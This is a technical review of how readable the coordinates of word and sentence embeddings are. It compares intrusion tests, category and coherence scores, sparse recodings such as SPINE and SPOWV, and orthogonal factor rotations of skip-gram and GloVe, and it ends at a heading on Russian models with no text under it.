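Şenel, Utlu and colleagues (2018), in *Semantic Structure and Interpretability of Word Embeddings*, compare each coordinate with SEMCAT, which contains 6,559 words in 110 categories such as *car*, *cooking* and *geography*. They argue that distances taken from an embedding need not reflect how people group words. To build SEMCAT, they started from 168 word lists on an educational website, dropped lists that were too specific or that only grouped words by grammar, and kept only words among the 50,000 most frequent in Wikipedia. A category has 91 words on average.

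Let $S_j$ be the set of $n_j$ words in category $j$, and $V_i^{+}(m)$ the top $m$ words on coordinate $i$. The score for the positive end is the percentage of the category's words that appear near the top:

$$IS^{+}_{i,j}=\frac{|S_j\cap V_i^{+}(\lambda n_j)|}{n_j}\times 100$$

$IS^{-}_{i,j}$ is the same score computed from the bottom of the list. A larger $\lambda$ makes the test more lenient, and Şenel and colleagues recommend 5. With $\lambda = 5$ and a category of 91 words, one checks the top 455 words on the coordinate. If they include 20 of the 91, the score is 22. Each coordinate gets its highest score over both ends and all 110 categories, and the embedding's score is the average over its coordinates.

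Taking the highest of 220 comparisons lets chance raise the score. A random list of 455 words out of 50,000 contains on average just under one of the 91 category words, or 0.9 per cent of them. But random vectors score 5.1 overall, because only the best match for each coordinate counts. GloVe's 12.0 should therefore be compared with 5.1 rather than with zero.

A coordinate can only score well if its theme is on the list. Şenel and colleagues acknowledge that people can group words in an almost unlimited number of ways, such as by colour (*sun*, *lemon*, *honey*) or slowness (*snail*, *tractor*, *tortoise*). One of Musil and Mareček's ICA coordinates collects the surnames of famous people called David, a theme that is easy to recognise once pointed out but unlikely to be the subject of a school word list. Narrow themes can also score low. If a coordinate ranks 30 kinds of fruit above all other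 words and the nearest category is a list of 91 foods, those fruits can give it a score of only 33.

The score also depends on the length of the category word lists. When Şenel and colleagues kept only the 40 per cent of each category's words closest to its centre, the score for random vectors rose from 5.1 to 6.7 and GloVe's fell from 12.0 to 8.9. This reduced GloVe's lead over random vectors from 6.9 points to 2.2, although its vectors had not changed.

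### Paths and co-occurrence

A larger source of human knowledge is ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts in which a link might connect *lemon* with *yellow*. Balogh, Berend and colleagues, in *Understanding the Semantic Content of Sparse Word Embeddings* (2020), took the ten highest words on each coordinate and measured how many links separate each pair. For $n$ words, the average path length is

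$$\mathrm{APL}=\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j}\mathrm{path}(w_i,w_j)$$

The average path length was 1.87 for *maize, crops, wheat, grain* and six other farming words, compared with 3.96 for ten random words with a value of zero on the same coordinate. Across three kinds of sparse embedding, the top words had shorter paths than the zero-valued words on 66 to 73 per cent of coordinates, where chance would give about half.

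Short paths can be misleading because each link may be a different kind of relation. *Trad* and *volcanologist* are connected through *music*, *rock*, the French word *géologie* and *volcanology*, a path that depends on *rock* having two meanings. Balogh and colleagues tested only sparse embeddings. In GloVe or word2vec hardly any value is exactly zero, so one would have to choose the comparison words another way, such as from the middle of the ranking.

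Topic modellers have an automatic measure of their own, called topic coherence. It is the average association between pairs of top words in a reference collection of text, often in the form of normalised pointwise mutual information:

$$\mathrm{NPMI}(a,b)=\frac{\log\dfrac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}}{-\log P(a,b)}$$

The probabilities are the shares of passages that contain $a$, $b$ or both. If each word appears in one passage in 1,000 and both appear in one in 10,000, they occur together 100 times as often as chance predicts, and the value is 0.5. The value is 0 for unrelated words and 1 for words that always appear together.

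Coherence works best for words that people use together, such as *court* and *judge*. It can miss words that are interchangeable. Sun and colleagues show a coordinate whose top words are *hugely, enormously, immensely, wildly* and *tremendously*. It is easy to label, but writers seldom use two of these words in the same passage. Applying coherence to GloVe or word2vec is also somewhat circular, because both methods learn from co-occurrence. A high score may partly reflect a resemblance between the reference texts and the training texts.

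### Language models as judges

Musil and Mareček also gave the intrusion test to two of OpenAI's language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The prompt listed five words and asked for the one that did not fit. They made five questions for each end of a coordinate, drawing the four related words at random from the top 20 each time. GPT-3.5 favoured words in certain positions, so they asked every question five times, moving each word through all five positions, and counted the intruder as found if at least three of the five answers were right.

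This rule changes the chance level. A model that guessed independently each time would get three or more of the five right in about 6 per cent of cases, and one that always chose the same position would be right exactly once in five and never pass. Only a model that stuck to one randomly chosen word would pass 20 per cent of the time, which is the baseline Musil and Mareček list for both people and models. The models' scores may therefore be further above chance than they look.

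A language model may also be the wrong judge for some questions. Its training text probably included the facts that the Spectra is a car and that Jodel made aircraft, so it could find a theme where most people see a list of odd names. It was also trained on the same kind of text as the word vectors, so it might detect a pattern of use that no person could name. Both models are old, and newer ones may make different mistakes.

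### How well automatic scores agree with people

Human judges agree only moderately with one another, which limits how well any automatic score can match them. A common measure of agreement is Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 if judges agree no more often than by chance and 1 if they always agree. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* reports a kappa of 0.40 for dense vectors and 0.45 for sparse ones. (The paper's text states that agreement rose from 57 to 71 per cent, but its results table lists those figures as accuracies and shows agreement rising from 70 to 77 per cent.) The kappas are consistent with the table's figures if two judges count as agreeing whenever both are right or both are wrong. Prouteau and colleagues found lower kappas, 0.26 for SPINE and 0.21 for their own vectors, though their judges had more answers to choose from.

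Musil and Mareček made the most direct comparison with people. Human judges found the intruder in 31 per cent of the questions about word2vec coordinates and 42 per cent of those about ICA coordinates. GPT-3.5 scored about 28 and 46 per cent, and the gap was wider still with GPT-4. It is encouraging that people and models ranked the two representations in the same order, but these averages don't show whether they found the same coordinates readable. The models also answered different questions from the people, drawn from the top 20 words instead of the top four.

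Dictionary-based similarity did much worse. Chang and colleagues averaged the WordNet similarity of the words in each question, and this average had a correlation of only 0.109 with the share of judges who found the intruder. They also found that topic models that predicted unseen documents better often did worse with human judges, so a good statistical fit can't replace the intruder test.

Şenel and colleagues offer their category score as a replacement for the intrusion test but do not compare the two on the same coordinates. Sun and colleagues report no such comparison for the distance ratio either. Balogh and colleagues found correlations of −0.53 to −0.60 between path length and how well a ConceptNet label fitted a coordinate. These correlations show that two scores from the same graph agree, but they involve no human judgments.

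There is some evidence that the distance ratio and human judges can disagree. The judges in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* found intruders more often on its sparse vectors than on the dense originals, which suggests that the sparse vectors were more readable. Park and colleagues made sparse vectors with the same method, but these scored as less readable on their distance ratio than the dense skip-gram and GloVe vectors. The two studies used different training texts and chose coordinates differently, so their results are not directly comparable.

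*Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?* (Hoyle, Goel and colleagues, 2021) compared coherence scores with human ratings and intrusion tests for one classical and two neural topic models. The automatic scores identified a best model, but the human judgements did not. Researchers had developed coherence for older models, then used it to rank newer ones without checking it against human judgement again. The same problem could arise when they apply a score developed for topics to word vectors, or one developed for sparse vectors to dense ones.

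## What comparisons with sparse embeddings found

In every comparison that tested both kinds of vector with human judges, the judges found the intruder more often on sparse coordinates than on dense ones. Studies differed in how readable the dense vectors were. On five-word questions, where guessing gives 20 per cent, judges found the intruder on dense coordinates 57 per cent of the time in one study and 23 to 26 per cent in another.

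### Tests from 2012 and 2015

Murphy and colleagues worked before GloVe and word2vec existed, so their dense vectors came from singular value decomposition (SVD). For each of 35,560 words, they counted its grammatical neighbours in 16 billion words of web text and its occurrences in 10 million web documents, then used SVD to compress each set of counts to 1,000 coordinates. They made dense vectors from the resulting 2,000 numbers per word with another SVD and sparse vectors with NNSE, so the two sets differ only in the last step.

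Their questions had six words, which puts guessing at 16.7 per cent. Three crowd workers answered each question and the majority answer counted. The table gives the percentage of intruders they found:

| Coordinates | SVD | NNSE |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 44.0 | 72.0 |
| 300 | 46.3 | 92.3 |
| 1,000 | 27.7 | 85.7 |

The top words of a typical SVD coordinate were *plan, engine, e, rock* and *very*, while those of a typical NNSE coordinate were *delhi, india, bombay, chennai* and *madras*. The strongest SVD coordinate for *pear* had *action* and *records* at the top, while its strongest NNSE coordinate had *raspberry, peach, pear, mango* and *melon*. Some questions were too easy, such as one that put the adverb *quickly* among parts of a house.

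SVD did much better than chance at 300 coordinates. Corrected for guessing, its score of 46.3 per cent means that about 36 per cent of the coordinates were readable. That share fell to 13 per cent at 1,000 coordinates. SVD orders its axes by variance, so the larger set adds axes with less variance, which seem to be harder to read. NNSE was also most readable at 300 coordinates, although it needed 1,000 to match SVD on similarity tasks.

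Luo, Liu and colleagues (2015), in *Online Learning of Interpretable Word Embeddings*, changed skip-gram so that no coordinate could be negative. Their simpler version resets to zero any coordinate that a training step makes negative. If many coordinates are reset at once, the vector ends up far from where the gradient step would have put it. The improved version therefore shortens the step, repeatedly multiplying the learning rate by 0.6 until fewer than one coordinate in 60 would cross zero or the rate reaches a fixed minimum. It also uses the same vector for a word as middle word and as neighbour.

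On six-word questions, people found 32.6 per cent of the intruders for ordinary skip-gram, 61.4 per cent for the simpler version, 94.8 per cent for the improved one and 92.0 per cent for NNSE. Luo and colleagues don't say how many people or questions this involved.

Their training objective has no sparsity penalty, but non-negativity probably has a similar effect. Two vectors without negative values have a dot product of zero only if no coordinate is positive in both. Negative sampling pushes the dot products of unrelated words toward zero, so those words should end up with positive values on different coordinates.

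The improved version has only 300 coordinates, so vectors can become readable without getting longer. This is consistent with the earlier argument that 300 axes are too few for every feature to have its own, because the intrusion test only checks whether the top words of each coordinate share a theme. It doesn't measure how many features are left without a coordinate.

### Sparse codes made from GloVe and word2vec

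Most later methods recode dense vectors that have already been trained. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* writes each vector as a weighted sum of entries from a learned dictionary, with an L1 penalty on the weights, a method later papers call SPOWV. It turned 300-coordinate GloVe and skip-gram vectors into codes with 3,000 coordinates, more than 90 per cent of them zero. It did the same, with shorter codes, for 50-coordinate GC vectors and 48-coordinate multilingual vectors.

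The human test used the 25 highest-variance coordinates of each model and pooled the results, giving 100 questions each for the dense and sparse vectors. The three judges found 61, 53 and 56 per cent of the intruders on the dense coordinates (an average of 57) and 71, 70 and 72 per cent on the sparse ones (an average of 71). Sparse coding probably helped, but the size of the gain is uncertain because, with so few questions, the standard error of the difference could be as large as 7 points.

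Subramanian and colleagues used a neural network for SPINE. It is an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its input after passing it through an intermediate layer. The layer has 1,000 units here, and their values become the new coordinates. For a dense vector $x$, the code $z$ and the reconstruction $\tilde x$ are

$$z=f(xW_e+b_e),\qquad \tilde x=zW_o+b_o$$

where the matrices $W$ and offsets $b$ are learned and $f$ cuts off all values below 0 and above 1. During training the network sees a slightly noisy copy of $x$, which makes the codes somewhat sparser. For $N$ words, training minimises

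$$\frac1N\sum_{x}\lVert x-\tilde x\rVert^2+\sum_{h}\max(0,\rho_h-0.15)^2+\frac1N\sum_{x}\sum_{h}z_h(1-z_h)$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises any unit $h$ whose average value over all words, $\rho_h$, exceeds 0.15. A unit could avoid this penalty without being sparse by having the value 0.15 for every word. The third term penalises such intermediate values, because $z_h(1-z_h)$ is zero only when $z_h$ is 0 or 1. Together, the second and third terms favour units that are fully on for at most about 15 per cent of the words.

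SPINE allows 150 active coordinates per word, compared with about 50 in the largest NNSE model and the 10 to 20 properties that people list for a concept. It is therefore much less sparse than the psychological argument for it suggests.

Subramanian and colleagues also tried an L1 penalty in place of the second and third terms. At the same reconstruction error, the top words were less coherent by an automatic measure. They point out that an L1 penalty is the same whether nonzero values are spread across many coordinates or some coordinates are zero for every word, and they saw signs of such unused coordinates in their experiments.

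The human test used SPINE and SPOWV versions of both GloVe and word2vec, each with 1,000 coordinates. Each condition had 300 five-word questions, and the majority of three crowd workers decided each answer. Guessing would give 20 per cent, with a standard error of $\sqrt{0.2\times0.8/300}$, or 2.3 points.

| Vectors | Intruders found (%) | Standard errors above chance | Estimated readable share (%) |
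|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 22.97 | 1.3 | 4 |
| word2vec | 26.08 | 2.6 | 8 |
| SPOWV from GloVe | 28.18 | 3.5 | 10 |
| SPOWV from word2vec | 41.75 | 9.4 | 27 |
| SPINE from GloVe | 68.35 | 20.9 | 60 |
| SPINE from word2vec | 74.83 | 23.7 | 69 |

GloVe's score is barely distinguishable from chance, because random guessing would do as well about one time in ten. Word2vec's score is only slightly above chance, but the difference is fairly clear. The gap between the two scores is smaller than its standard error, so the test doesn't show that word2vec is more readable than GloVe.

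However, the workers were probably not guessing at random on the dense vectors. If three people guess at random among five words, at least two agree 52 per cent of the time and all three agree 4 per cent. The figures were 76 and 22 per cent for GloVe, and 77 and 18 per cent for word2vec. The workers must often have agreed on a wrong word, as Musil and Mareček's judges did. Perhaps one of the top words stood out more than the intruder, or many workers favoured the same position on the screen.

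### Why the scores disagree

Dense vectors scored 57 per cent in the SPOWV study and about 25 per cent in the SPINE study. SPOWV vectors scored 71 per cent in the first study and between 28 and 42 per cent in the second. Both studies used the same kind of question, so the lower scores must come from differences in the vectors, the choice of coordinates, the vocabulary or the judges.

The mixture of models cannot explain much by itself. If the GloVe and skip-gram coordinates had scored 25 per cent in the SPOWV study too, GC and the multilingual model would have needed to average 89 per cent to bring the overall average up to 57. If two of the four sparse versions had scored 28 and 42 per cent, the other two would have needed an impossible average of 107 per cent.

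Careless crowd workers are a better explanation for the fall, but SPINE's own scores limit their effect. Even if every SPINE coordinate were perfectly readable, the workers must have found the intruder by looking rather than by luck in at least 60 to 69 per cent of the questions. With equal care, they would still have scored at least 42 to 45 per cent on a dense embedding that scores 57 per cent with good judges. The majority vote doesn't help explain the fall, since combining three answers tends to raise the score when each judge is right more than half the time.

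A third experiment, from *Word Equations*, compared SPOWV, again with 3,000 coordinates, with dense vectors from fastText. Like the SPINE study, it chose coordinates at random and used crowd workers. The workers found the intruder 31 per cent of the time for fastText and 77 per cent for SPOWV, so random choice and crowd work don't by themselves explain SPOWV's score of 42 per cent in the SPINE study.

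A more likely cause is that the SPINE study cut SPOWV to 1,000 coordinates to match SPINE's length but kept the other recommended settings, which SPOWV's inventors had tuned for longer codes. Subramanian and colleagues had chosen SPINE's settings at that length using an automatic coherence score, so their comparison favours SPINE. If the shorter SPOWV codes contained many nearly unused coordinates, a random sample would include them, while choosing coordinates by variance would have left them out.

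*Word Equations* also made its questions easier in two ways. It used only common lower-case words, and the intruder could be any word from the bottom half of the list, even one that didn't rank high on another coordinate. These choices may explain some of the 77 per cent, and the different starting vectors may matter too.

For the dense vectors, the choice of coordinates seems to matter most. The table corrects each of the main results for guessing so that they are all on one scale.

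| Dense vectors | Coordinates in the test | Intruders found (%) | Estimated readable share (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, Subramanian and colleagues | all 300 | 23 | 4 |
| word2vec, Subramanian and colleagues | all 300 | 26 | 8 |
| SVD, Murphy and colleagues | random 300 of 1,000 | 28 | 13 |
| fastText, *Word Equations* | random | 31 | 14 |
| skip-gram, Luo and colleagues | all | 33 | 19 |
| SVD, Murphy and colleagues | the 300 with most variance | 46 | 36 |
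| four models, *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* | the 25 with most variance in each | 57 | 46 |

The two highest figures come from the tests that favoured coordinates with high variance. Musil and Mareček tested every word2vec coordinate, and their figure of 31 per cent fits with the lower group. The studies differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence at best, but it suggests that 57 per cent is a poor estimate for a typical GloVe or word2vec coordinate.

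A high-variance coordinate doesn't always have a clear theme. *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* lists the top words of GC's five highest-variance coordinates, including *due, positive, equal, focus, respect* and *sergeant, comments, critics, she, videos*. Few people could name a theme for either group. However, most of these words are common, so a rare intruder could have stood out just because it was rare. In the SPINE study, all words came from the 17,000 most frequent, which would have weakened this clue. Repeating the test on one set of vectors, once with the highest-variance coordinates and once with random ones, would test this explanation.

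### Words and communities as coordinates

*Word Equations* tests a method of its own as well. SPOWV's dictionary entries are vectors that someone must inspect before naming them. *Word Equations* uses the vectors of 3,000 ordinary words as the dictionary instead, so every coordinate comes with a label. It adds 11 directions for grammar and capital letters, calculated mostly by averaging, such as the mean vector of all nouns. Leaving out the grammatical terms, the equation for *tornado* begins

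$$\text{tornado}\approx0.72\,\text{hurricane}+0.28\,\text{typhoon}+0.23\,\text{tractor}+\dots$$

It also contains $-0.10$ times *opium*, which a reader can see but not easily explain.

People found 80 per cent of the intruders on these coordinates without labels, and 84 per cent with them. The score without labels is too close to SPOWV's 77 per cent to be good evidence that these coordinates are easier to read. But it does show that a dictionary of existing words can be about as readable as one optimised freely in training.

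Prouteau, Dugué and colleagues (2022), in *Are Embedding Spaces Interpretable?*, compared SPINE with their own method, SINr, on 330 million words of French news. The vocabulary had 323,000 words, about 19 times as many as in the English SPINE study. SINr builds a network linking words that occur together, then splits it into communities, which are groups of words with many links among themselves. Each community becomes a coordinate, and a word's value depends on how many of its links go to that community.

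In French, judges named the intruder outright in 36 per cent of SPINE's questions, compared with 75 per cent in English. In another 20 per cent of the French questions for SPINE, they hesitated between the intruder and another word. SINr scored 35 per cent with 4,708 coordinates and 31 per cent with 22,807. These figures are not directly comparable with the English ones, because the French questions had four words and judges could express doubt.

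If all the judges had been forced to choose, and those who hesitated had been right half the time and those who saw no difference a quarter of the time, SPINE would have scored about 51 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. By this rough conversion, about 35 per cent of its coordinates were readable, half the English estimate. The larger vocabulary could plausibly explain the rest of the drop, but the language, training text and judges also changed.

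Neither the 2022 paper nor its 2024 successor ran the French test on dense vectors. The 2024 paper's figure of 26 per cent for word2vec comes from the SPINE study, which used a much smaller English vocabulary. If SPINE lost half its readable coordinates between the two tests, the word2vec score might have changed too.

Xia and Zhu (2023), in *Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation*, write each word as a non-negative combination of the other words in the vocabulary. They put the dense word vectors in the columns of a matrix $X$ and look for a sparse matrix $C$ such that $X\approx XC$. The diagonal of $C$ must be zero so that no word can represent itself. The coefficients in $C$ become the new vectors.

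They used GloVe and word2vec as the baselines, but replaced human judges with the distance ratio. GloVe scored 0.99 and word2vec 0.98. On the two sets of vectors, SPOWV scored 1.12 and 1.08, SPINE 1.25 and 1.28, and the new method 1.27 and 1.34. Sparse vectors can score well on this ratio even when their coordinates are meaningless. The random sparse vectors in the earlier example have a ratio of about 1.41 with straight-line distances. Vectors with more non-zero coordinates would gain less from this, but without human judgements the ranking is weak evidence of interpretability.

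Xia and Zhu also trained SPINE twice and report an overlap of only 7 per cent between its top five coordinates in the two runs. They don't say how they matched the coordinates, so the overlap could be low only because the coordinates came out in a different order. Prouteau and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing nearest neighbours, and they too found SPINE unstable. More than 80 per cent of a word's neighbours usually changed between runs, compared with 38 to 50 per cent for word2vec and fewer for SINr, so although recoding made the coordinates easier to read, it made the neighbourhoods less reliable.

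### What happens to performance

A sparse code made from a dense vector can add no information about the word except what comes from the shared dictionary, but it can still help a simple classifier. A linear model has one weight per coordinate, so 3,000 coordinates let it make distinctions that it could not make with 300.

*Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* found gains of this kind. Making the vectors sparse raised the average score over seven tasks from 76.2 to 79.4 for GloVe and from 78.0 to 79.4 for skip-gram. The two models with shorter vectors gained more, 5.3 and 6.7 points. Replacing every non-zero value with 1 lowered GloVe's average slightly, to 78.7, and raised skip-gram's to 79.8, so performance on these tasks depended mostly on which coordinates were active and much less on their values.

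SPINE's results depend on the starting vectors. SPINE vectors made from GloVe scored higher than the originals on all six classification tasks, by 0.8 to 5.8 points. Those made from word2vec scored higher on three tasks and lower on the other three. Agreement with human similarity ratings fell in both cases, from 66.8 to 64.8 for GloVe and from 68.4 to 62.8 for word2vec. The abstract's claim that the new vectors outperform popular embeddings is therefore too strong for word2vec.

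More readable vectors are not always more useful. In the SPINE study, SPOWV did better than SPINE in 8 of the 14 comparisons, even though people could read far fewer of its coordinates. It led by 7 points in sorting messages about IBM and Mac computers.

Subramanian and colleagues also varied the number of coordinates. With 2,000 or more, the lists of top words became more coherent but task performance fell severely, and with 500 the lists got worse. In the extreme case, every word would have its own coordinate. They call such vectors highly interpretable, which seems right, but the intrusion test could not confirm it because only one word on each coordinate would have a non-zero value, so the other three "top" words would be arbitrary.

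Sparse vectors can do much worse on tasks that depend on exact positions in the space. With about 20 non-zero values per word, the vectors of *Word Equations* scored 20 per cent on a set of analogies, compared with 88 per cent for fastText. Turning them back into dense vectors raised the score only to 33 per cent, so much of the loss came from poor reconstruction. With a weaker penalty and 127 non-zero values per word, the sparse vectors scored 50 per cent and the reconstructed ones 83 per cent.

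The same vectors did slightly better than fastText at telling positive from negative film reviews. The sparser version scored 86.5 per cent and fastText 85.4. The readable coordinates also made the classifier's weights easier to interpret, as intended. In the classifier trained on the less sparse version, the largest weights were negative for *dreadful* and *horrible* and positive for *fabulous*. One of the few puzzling weights was a positive one for *shall*. Its coordinate grouped formal words such as *henceforth*, *herein* and *thereof*, which presumably seldom appear in negative reviews.

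Xia and Zhu also found both gains and losses. Starting from GloVe vectors, their method raised accuracy on the computer messages from 71.6 to 80.8 per cent but lowered accuracy at identifying the structure of three-word noun phrases from 73.3 to 68.7 per cent.

Sparse embeddings often score lower than dense ones on word similarity, but not always. On the 100-million-word British National Corpus, SINr and SPINE both had a rank correlation of 0.66 with the MEN ratings, compared with 0.72 for word2vec. SINr took about nine minutes to train, roughly as long as word2vec, while SPINE took ten hours. When trained on a small text, Luo and colleagues' non-negative vectors beat ordinary skip-gram on all three sets of ratings. Murphy and colleagues found that SVD and NNSE reached nearly the same peak accuracy at predicting the brain activity of nine people as they thought about the properties of 60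 everyday things.

### Sparse autoencoders on sentence embeddings

Interest has since moved from single words to models that represent a whole sentence or document as one vector. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) counts early work on word2vec and GloVe among the forerunners of sparse autoencoders. Newer studies, however, seldom use those vectors as a baseline for how readable coordinates are. Barenholtz does use them as a baseline, but for what can be predicted from a language model's internal states.

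Park, Kim and Ko (2025), in *Decoding Dense Embeddings*, trained sparse autoencoders on SimLM, a model that represents search queries and text passages as vectors. The sparse codes had 32 times as many coordinates as the original vectors. For the intrusion test, they showed the language model GPT-4.1 mini the nine passages with the highest values on a coordinate and one random passage with a value of zero. When about 32 coordinates were active per passage, GPT-4.1 mini identified the random passage 86 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent expected from guessing.

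That is higher than SPINE's best score of 75 per cent, but it doesn't show that these coordinates are more readable than SPINE's. Nine passages give a judge much more information than four words do, and the judge here was a language model.

More active coordinates made the codes less readable but more accurate. With 128 active, the intrusion score fell to 76 per cent. A standard measure of search quality, which is higher when the right passage ranks nearer the top, was 0.411 for the original vectors, 0.328 for vectors rebuilt from 32 active coordinates, and 0.371 for those rebuilt from 128. Even with the sparsest version, people given short descriptions of a passage's active coordinates picked the right passage from ten options 94 per cent of the time.

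Shin and Kim (2026), in *Aligning Sentence Embeddings to Human Concepts via Sparse Autoencoders*, expanded the 1,024 coordinates of the sentence model E5 to 12,288, with 32 active at a time. These codes preserved about 93 per cent of the variance. A language model labelled most of a selection of the features from their top sentences, using names such as "Critical Reception of Media". One feature, which responds to *Ajax* as a football club, a ship and a Greek hero, is easy to label even though its sentences share only a spelling. Shin and Kim ran no intrusion test and did not apply the labelling procedure to E5's original coordinates, so their results don't show how much readability the autoencoder added.

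Iacus and Qi (2026), in *ISBC*, instead reduced each document vector to 16 yes-or-no coordinates, about six of them active. They compared these codes with other compression methods, including principal component analysis and a sparse autoencoder, and interpreted the codes by reading the documents that a coordinate or combination selects. On 127,600 news items, the 16 coordinates produced 12,174 different combinations. Such a short code can't give each topic its own coordinate, and much of the meaning lies in the combinations. Iacus and Qi say that their sparsity and independence penalties do not guarantee an interpretable result.

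## What rotating the same vectors shows

SPINE, a method for recoding word vectors sparsely, gives each word 1,000 coordinates instead of 300, rules out negative values and reproduces the original vectors only approximately. Any of these changes could explain why people find its coordinates easier to read. An orthogonal rotation is a cleaner test because it changes only the axes. It preserves all lengths and cosines, and reversing it restores the original vectors exactly. If coordinates become easier to read after a rotation, the direction of the old axes must have been part of the problem.

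### Factor rotation in psychology

Psychologists have rotated axes to make them readable since the 1930s. In factor analysis, they summarise the answers to a questionnaire by a few underlying quantities, called factors. Each question has a loading on each factor, which measures how closely the two are related. Park and colleagues, who applied the method to skip-gram and GloVe, illustrate it with six questions about engineering:

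| Question | Factor 1, before | Factor 2, before | Factor 1, after | Factor 2, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Felt prepared to define a problem | 0.76 | −0.39 | 0.83 | 0.15 |
| Felt prepared to think up solutions | 0.78 | −0.39 | 0.86 | 0.16 |
| Felt prepared to work out a solution in detail | 0.80 | −0.42 | 0.89 | 0.15 |
| Finds engineering topics interesting | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
| Finds solving engineering problems interesting | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
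| Finds engineering fascinating | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.16 | 0.91 |

Before the rotation, all six questions load heavily on factor 1, and factor 2 separates the two groups by sign. Rotating the factors by about 37 degrees gives each group its own factor, and these could be called problem solving and interest. The unrotated factor 1 resembles the first axis SVD produced earlier for *king*, *queen*, *bread* and *cheese*, on which all four words had the same value.

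To find a good rotation automatically, a program needs a formula for how tidy a table of loadings is. Park and colleagues use a family of formulas that Crawford and Ferguson published in 1970. If $\lambda_{ij}$ is the loading of row $i$ (a question or a word) on column $j$, the program looks for the rotation that minimises

$$f=(1-\kappa)\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\sum_{l\neq j}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{il}^2+\kappa\sum_{j}\sum_{i}\sum_{l\neq i}\lambda_{ij}^2\lambda_{lj}^2$$

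The first sum is large when a row has several large values. A row with values $a$ and $b$ adds $2a^2b^2$ to it, which is zero if either value is zero. On the questionnaire, the rotation lowers this sum from 1.50 to 0.23. For the four words, it is 1.64 on the turned axes and 0.03 on the axes for royalty and food, so the program would turn the axes back. The second sum is calculated the same way for columns, so it is large when many rows have large values in the same column.

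The number $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two sums. With $p$ rows and $m$ columns, the best-known choices are quartimax ($\kappa=0$), varimax ($\kappa=1/p$), parsimax ($\kappa=(m-1)/(p+m-2)$) and factor parsimony ($\kappa=1$). For a large vocabulary the first three values are all close to zero, but the second sum covers far more pairs, so even a small $\kappa$ can matter. The formula uses no information about meaning, so it can find readable axes only if the words already cluster along certain directions.

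### Skip-gram and GloVe before and after

Park and colleagues trained 300-coordinate skip-gram and GloVe vectors on 1.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, with a vocabulary of 306,491. They rotated both sets in several ways and scored the results with the distance ratio, which compares how far an intruder is from the top words with how far the top words are from one another. They also converted the same vectors into SPOWV sparse codes with 3,000 coordinates.

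| Vectors | Skip-gram | GloVe |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.258 | 1.095 |
| Quartimax | 1.479 | 1.248 |
| Varimax | 1.477 | 1.289 |
| Parsimax | 1.596 | 1.261 |
| Factor parsimony | 1.300 | 1.102 |
| SPOWV | 1.089 | 1.050 |
| SPOWV, non-negative | 1.081 | 1.074 |

The best rotation raised the ratio from 1.258 to 1.596 for skip-gram and from 1.095 to 1.289 for GloVe. Meaningless dense vectors score about 1.07, so GloVe moved from just above that level to well above it. Factor parsimony, which ignores the first sum, is a useful control. It hardly helped, so an arbitrary new set of axes is not enough.

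Rotating the skip-gram vectors did not change their scores on word similarity (a rank correlation of 0.374 on SimLex) or on semantic and syntactic analogies (66.8 and 65.2 per cent), because those tests use only cosines, which rotation preserves. Accuracy on four classification tasks changed by at most one percentage point. Small changes are possible because one of the classifiers Park and colleagues used, a random forest, splits the data on one coordinate at a time.

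They also tried oblique rotations, which do not keep the axes perpendicular. These rotations are a less clean test because they change the cosines between word vectors. For skip-gram, most of them raised the SimLex correlation to 0.422 and lowered accuracy on syntactic analogies to 62.4 per cent. With the same $\kappa$, oblique rotations scored lower on the distance ratio than orthogonal ones.

Park and colleagues show the top words of five randomly chosen skip-gram coordinates, before and after the parsimax rotation. The originals include:

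- householder, asked, indicted, there, ethnic
- mining, footballer, population, laps, settled
- score, two, best, three, four

The rotated ones include:

- twitter, facebook, youtube, myspace, internet
- paintings, portraits, painting, drawings, painter
- that, which, when, where, but

The third original list is mostly numbers. Park and colleagues say a few of the 300 original coordinates were readable like this, as one would expect by chance. The last rotated list has a grammatical theme instead of a topic, so a judge told to go by meaning might miss it.

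The criterion uses only squares, so its value is the same whether a theme lies at the positive or the negative end of an axis. For parsimax, the positive ends of the skip-gram coordinates averaged 1.60 and the negative ends 1.50. On some coordinates, the words at the two ends are related. One has *depends, depend, rely* at the top and *on, upon, onto* at the bottom. Another has *years, month, weeks* opposite *many, several, ago*.

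Words that occur side by side, such as *rely* and *on*, lie at opposite ends, probably because *rely* often has *on* next to it but seldom *depends*. Skip-gram can express this with a single coordinate if each word's context vector has the opposite sign from its word vector on that coordinate. The word vector of *rely* and the context vector of *on* are then both positive, which raises their dot product. The context vector of *depends* is negative, which lowers its dot product with the word vector of *rely*.

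### Why the sparse codes scored so low

In the same table, sparse codes score lower than the vectors they came from, the reverse of what the human judges in *Sparse Overcomplete Word Vector Representations* found. The judges are more believable here because they did the task that the ratio is meant to approximate, and because two later groups of judges, in the SPINE study and *Word Equations*, also identified the intruder more often with SPOWV codes than with dense vectors.

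The distance ratio also depends on how many coordinates are active, regardless of what the words mean. In the earlier example, meaningless codes with two active coordinates per word had a ratio of 2. With $n$ active coordinates of equal size, the same reasoning gives $1/(1-1/n)$, which is 1.11 if $n=10$ and 1.01 if $n=100$. SPOWV codes with 3,000 coordinates can have a few hundred active ones. Xia and Zhu used a version of the same ratio on different vectors and found that SPOWV scored higher than the original vectors, so the ratio does not rank the two consistently.

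This objection does not apply to Park and colleagues' main result. Rotation leaves the distance between any two words unchanged, so the ratio can rise only if the axes pick out different words that are closer together. These distances still measure similarity in the embedding, not similarity as people judge it. Park and colleagues used no human judges, which they considered impractical for so many conditions. Their figures are good evidence that rotation finds more coherent groups of words, but they don't show how many of those groups a person could name.

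### Principal axes in Russian models

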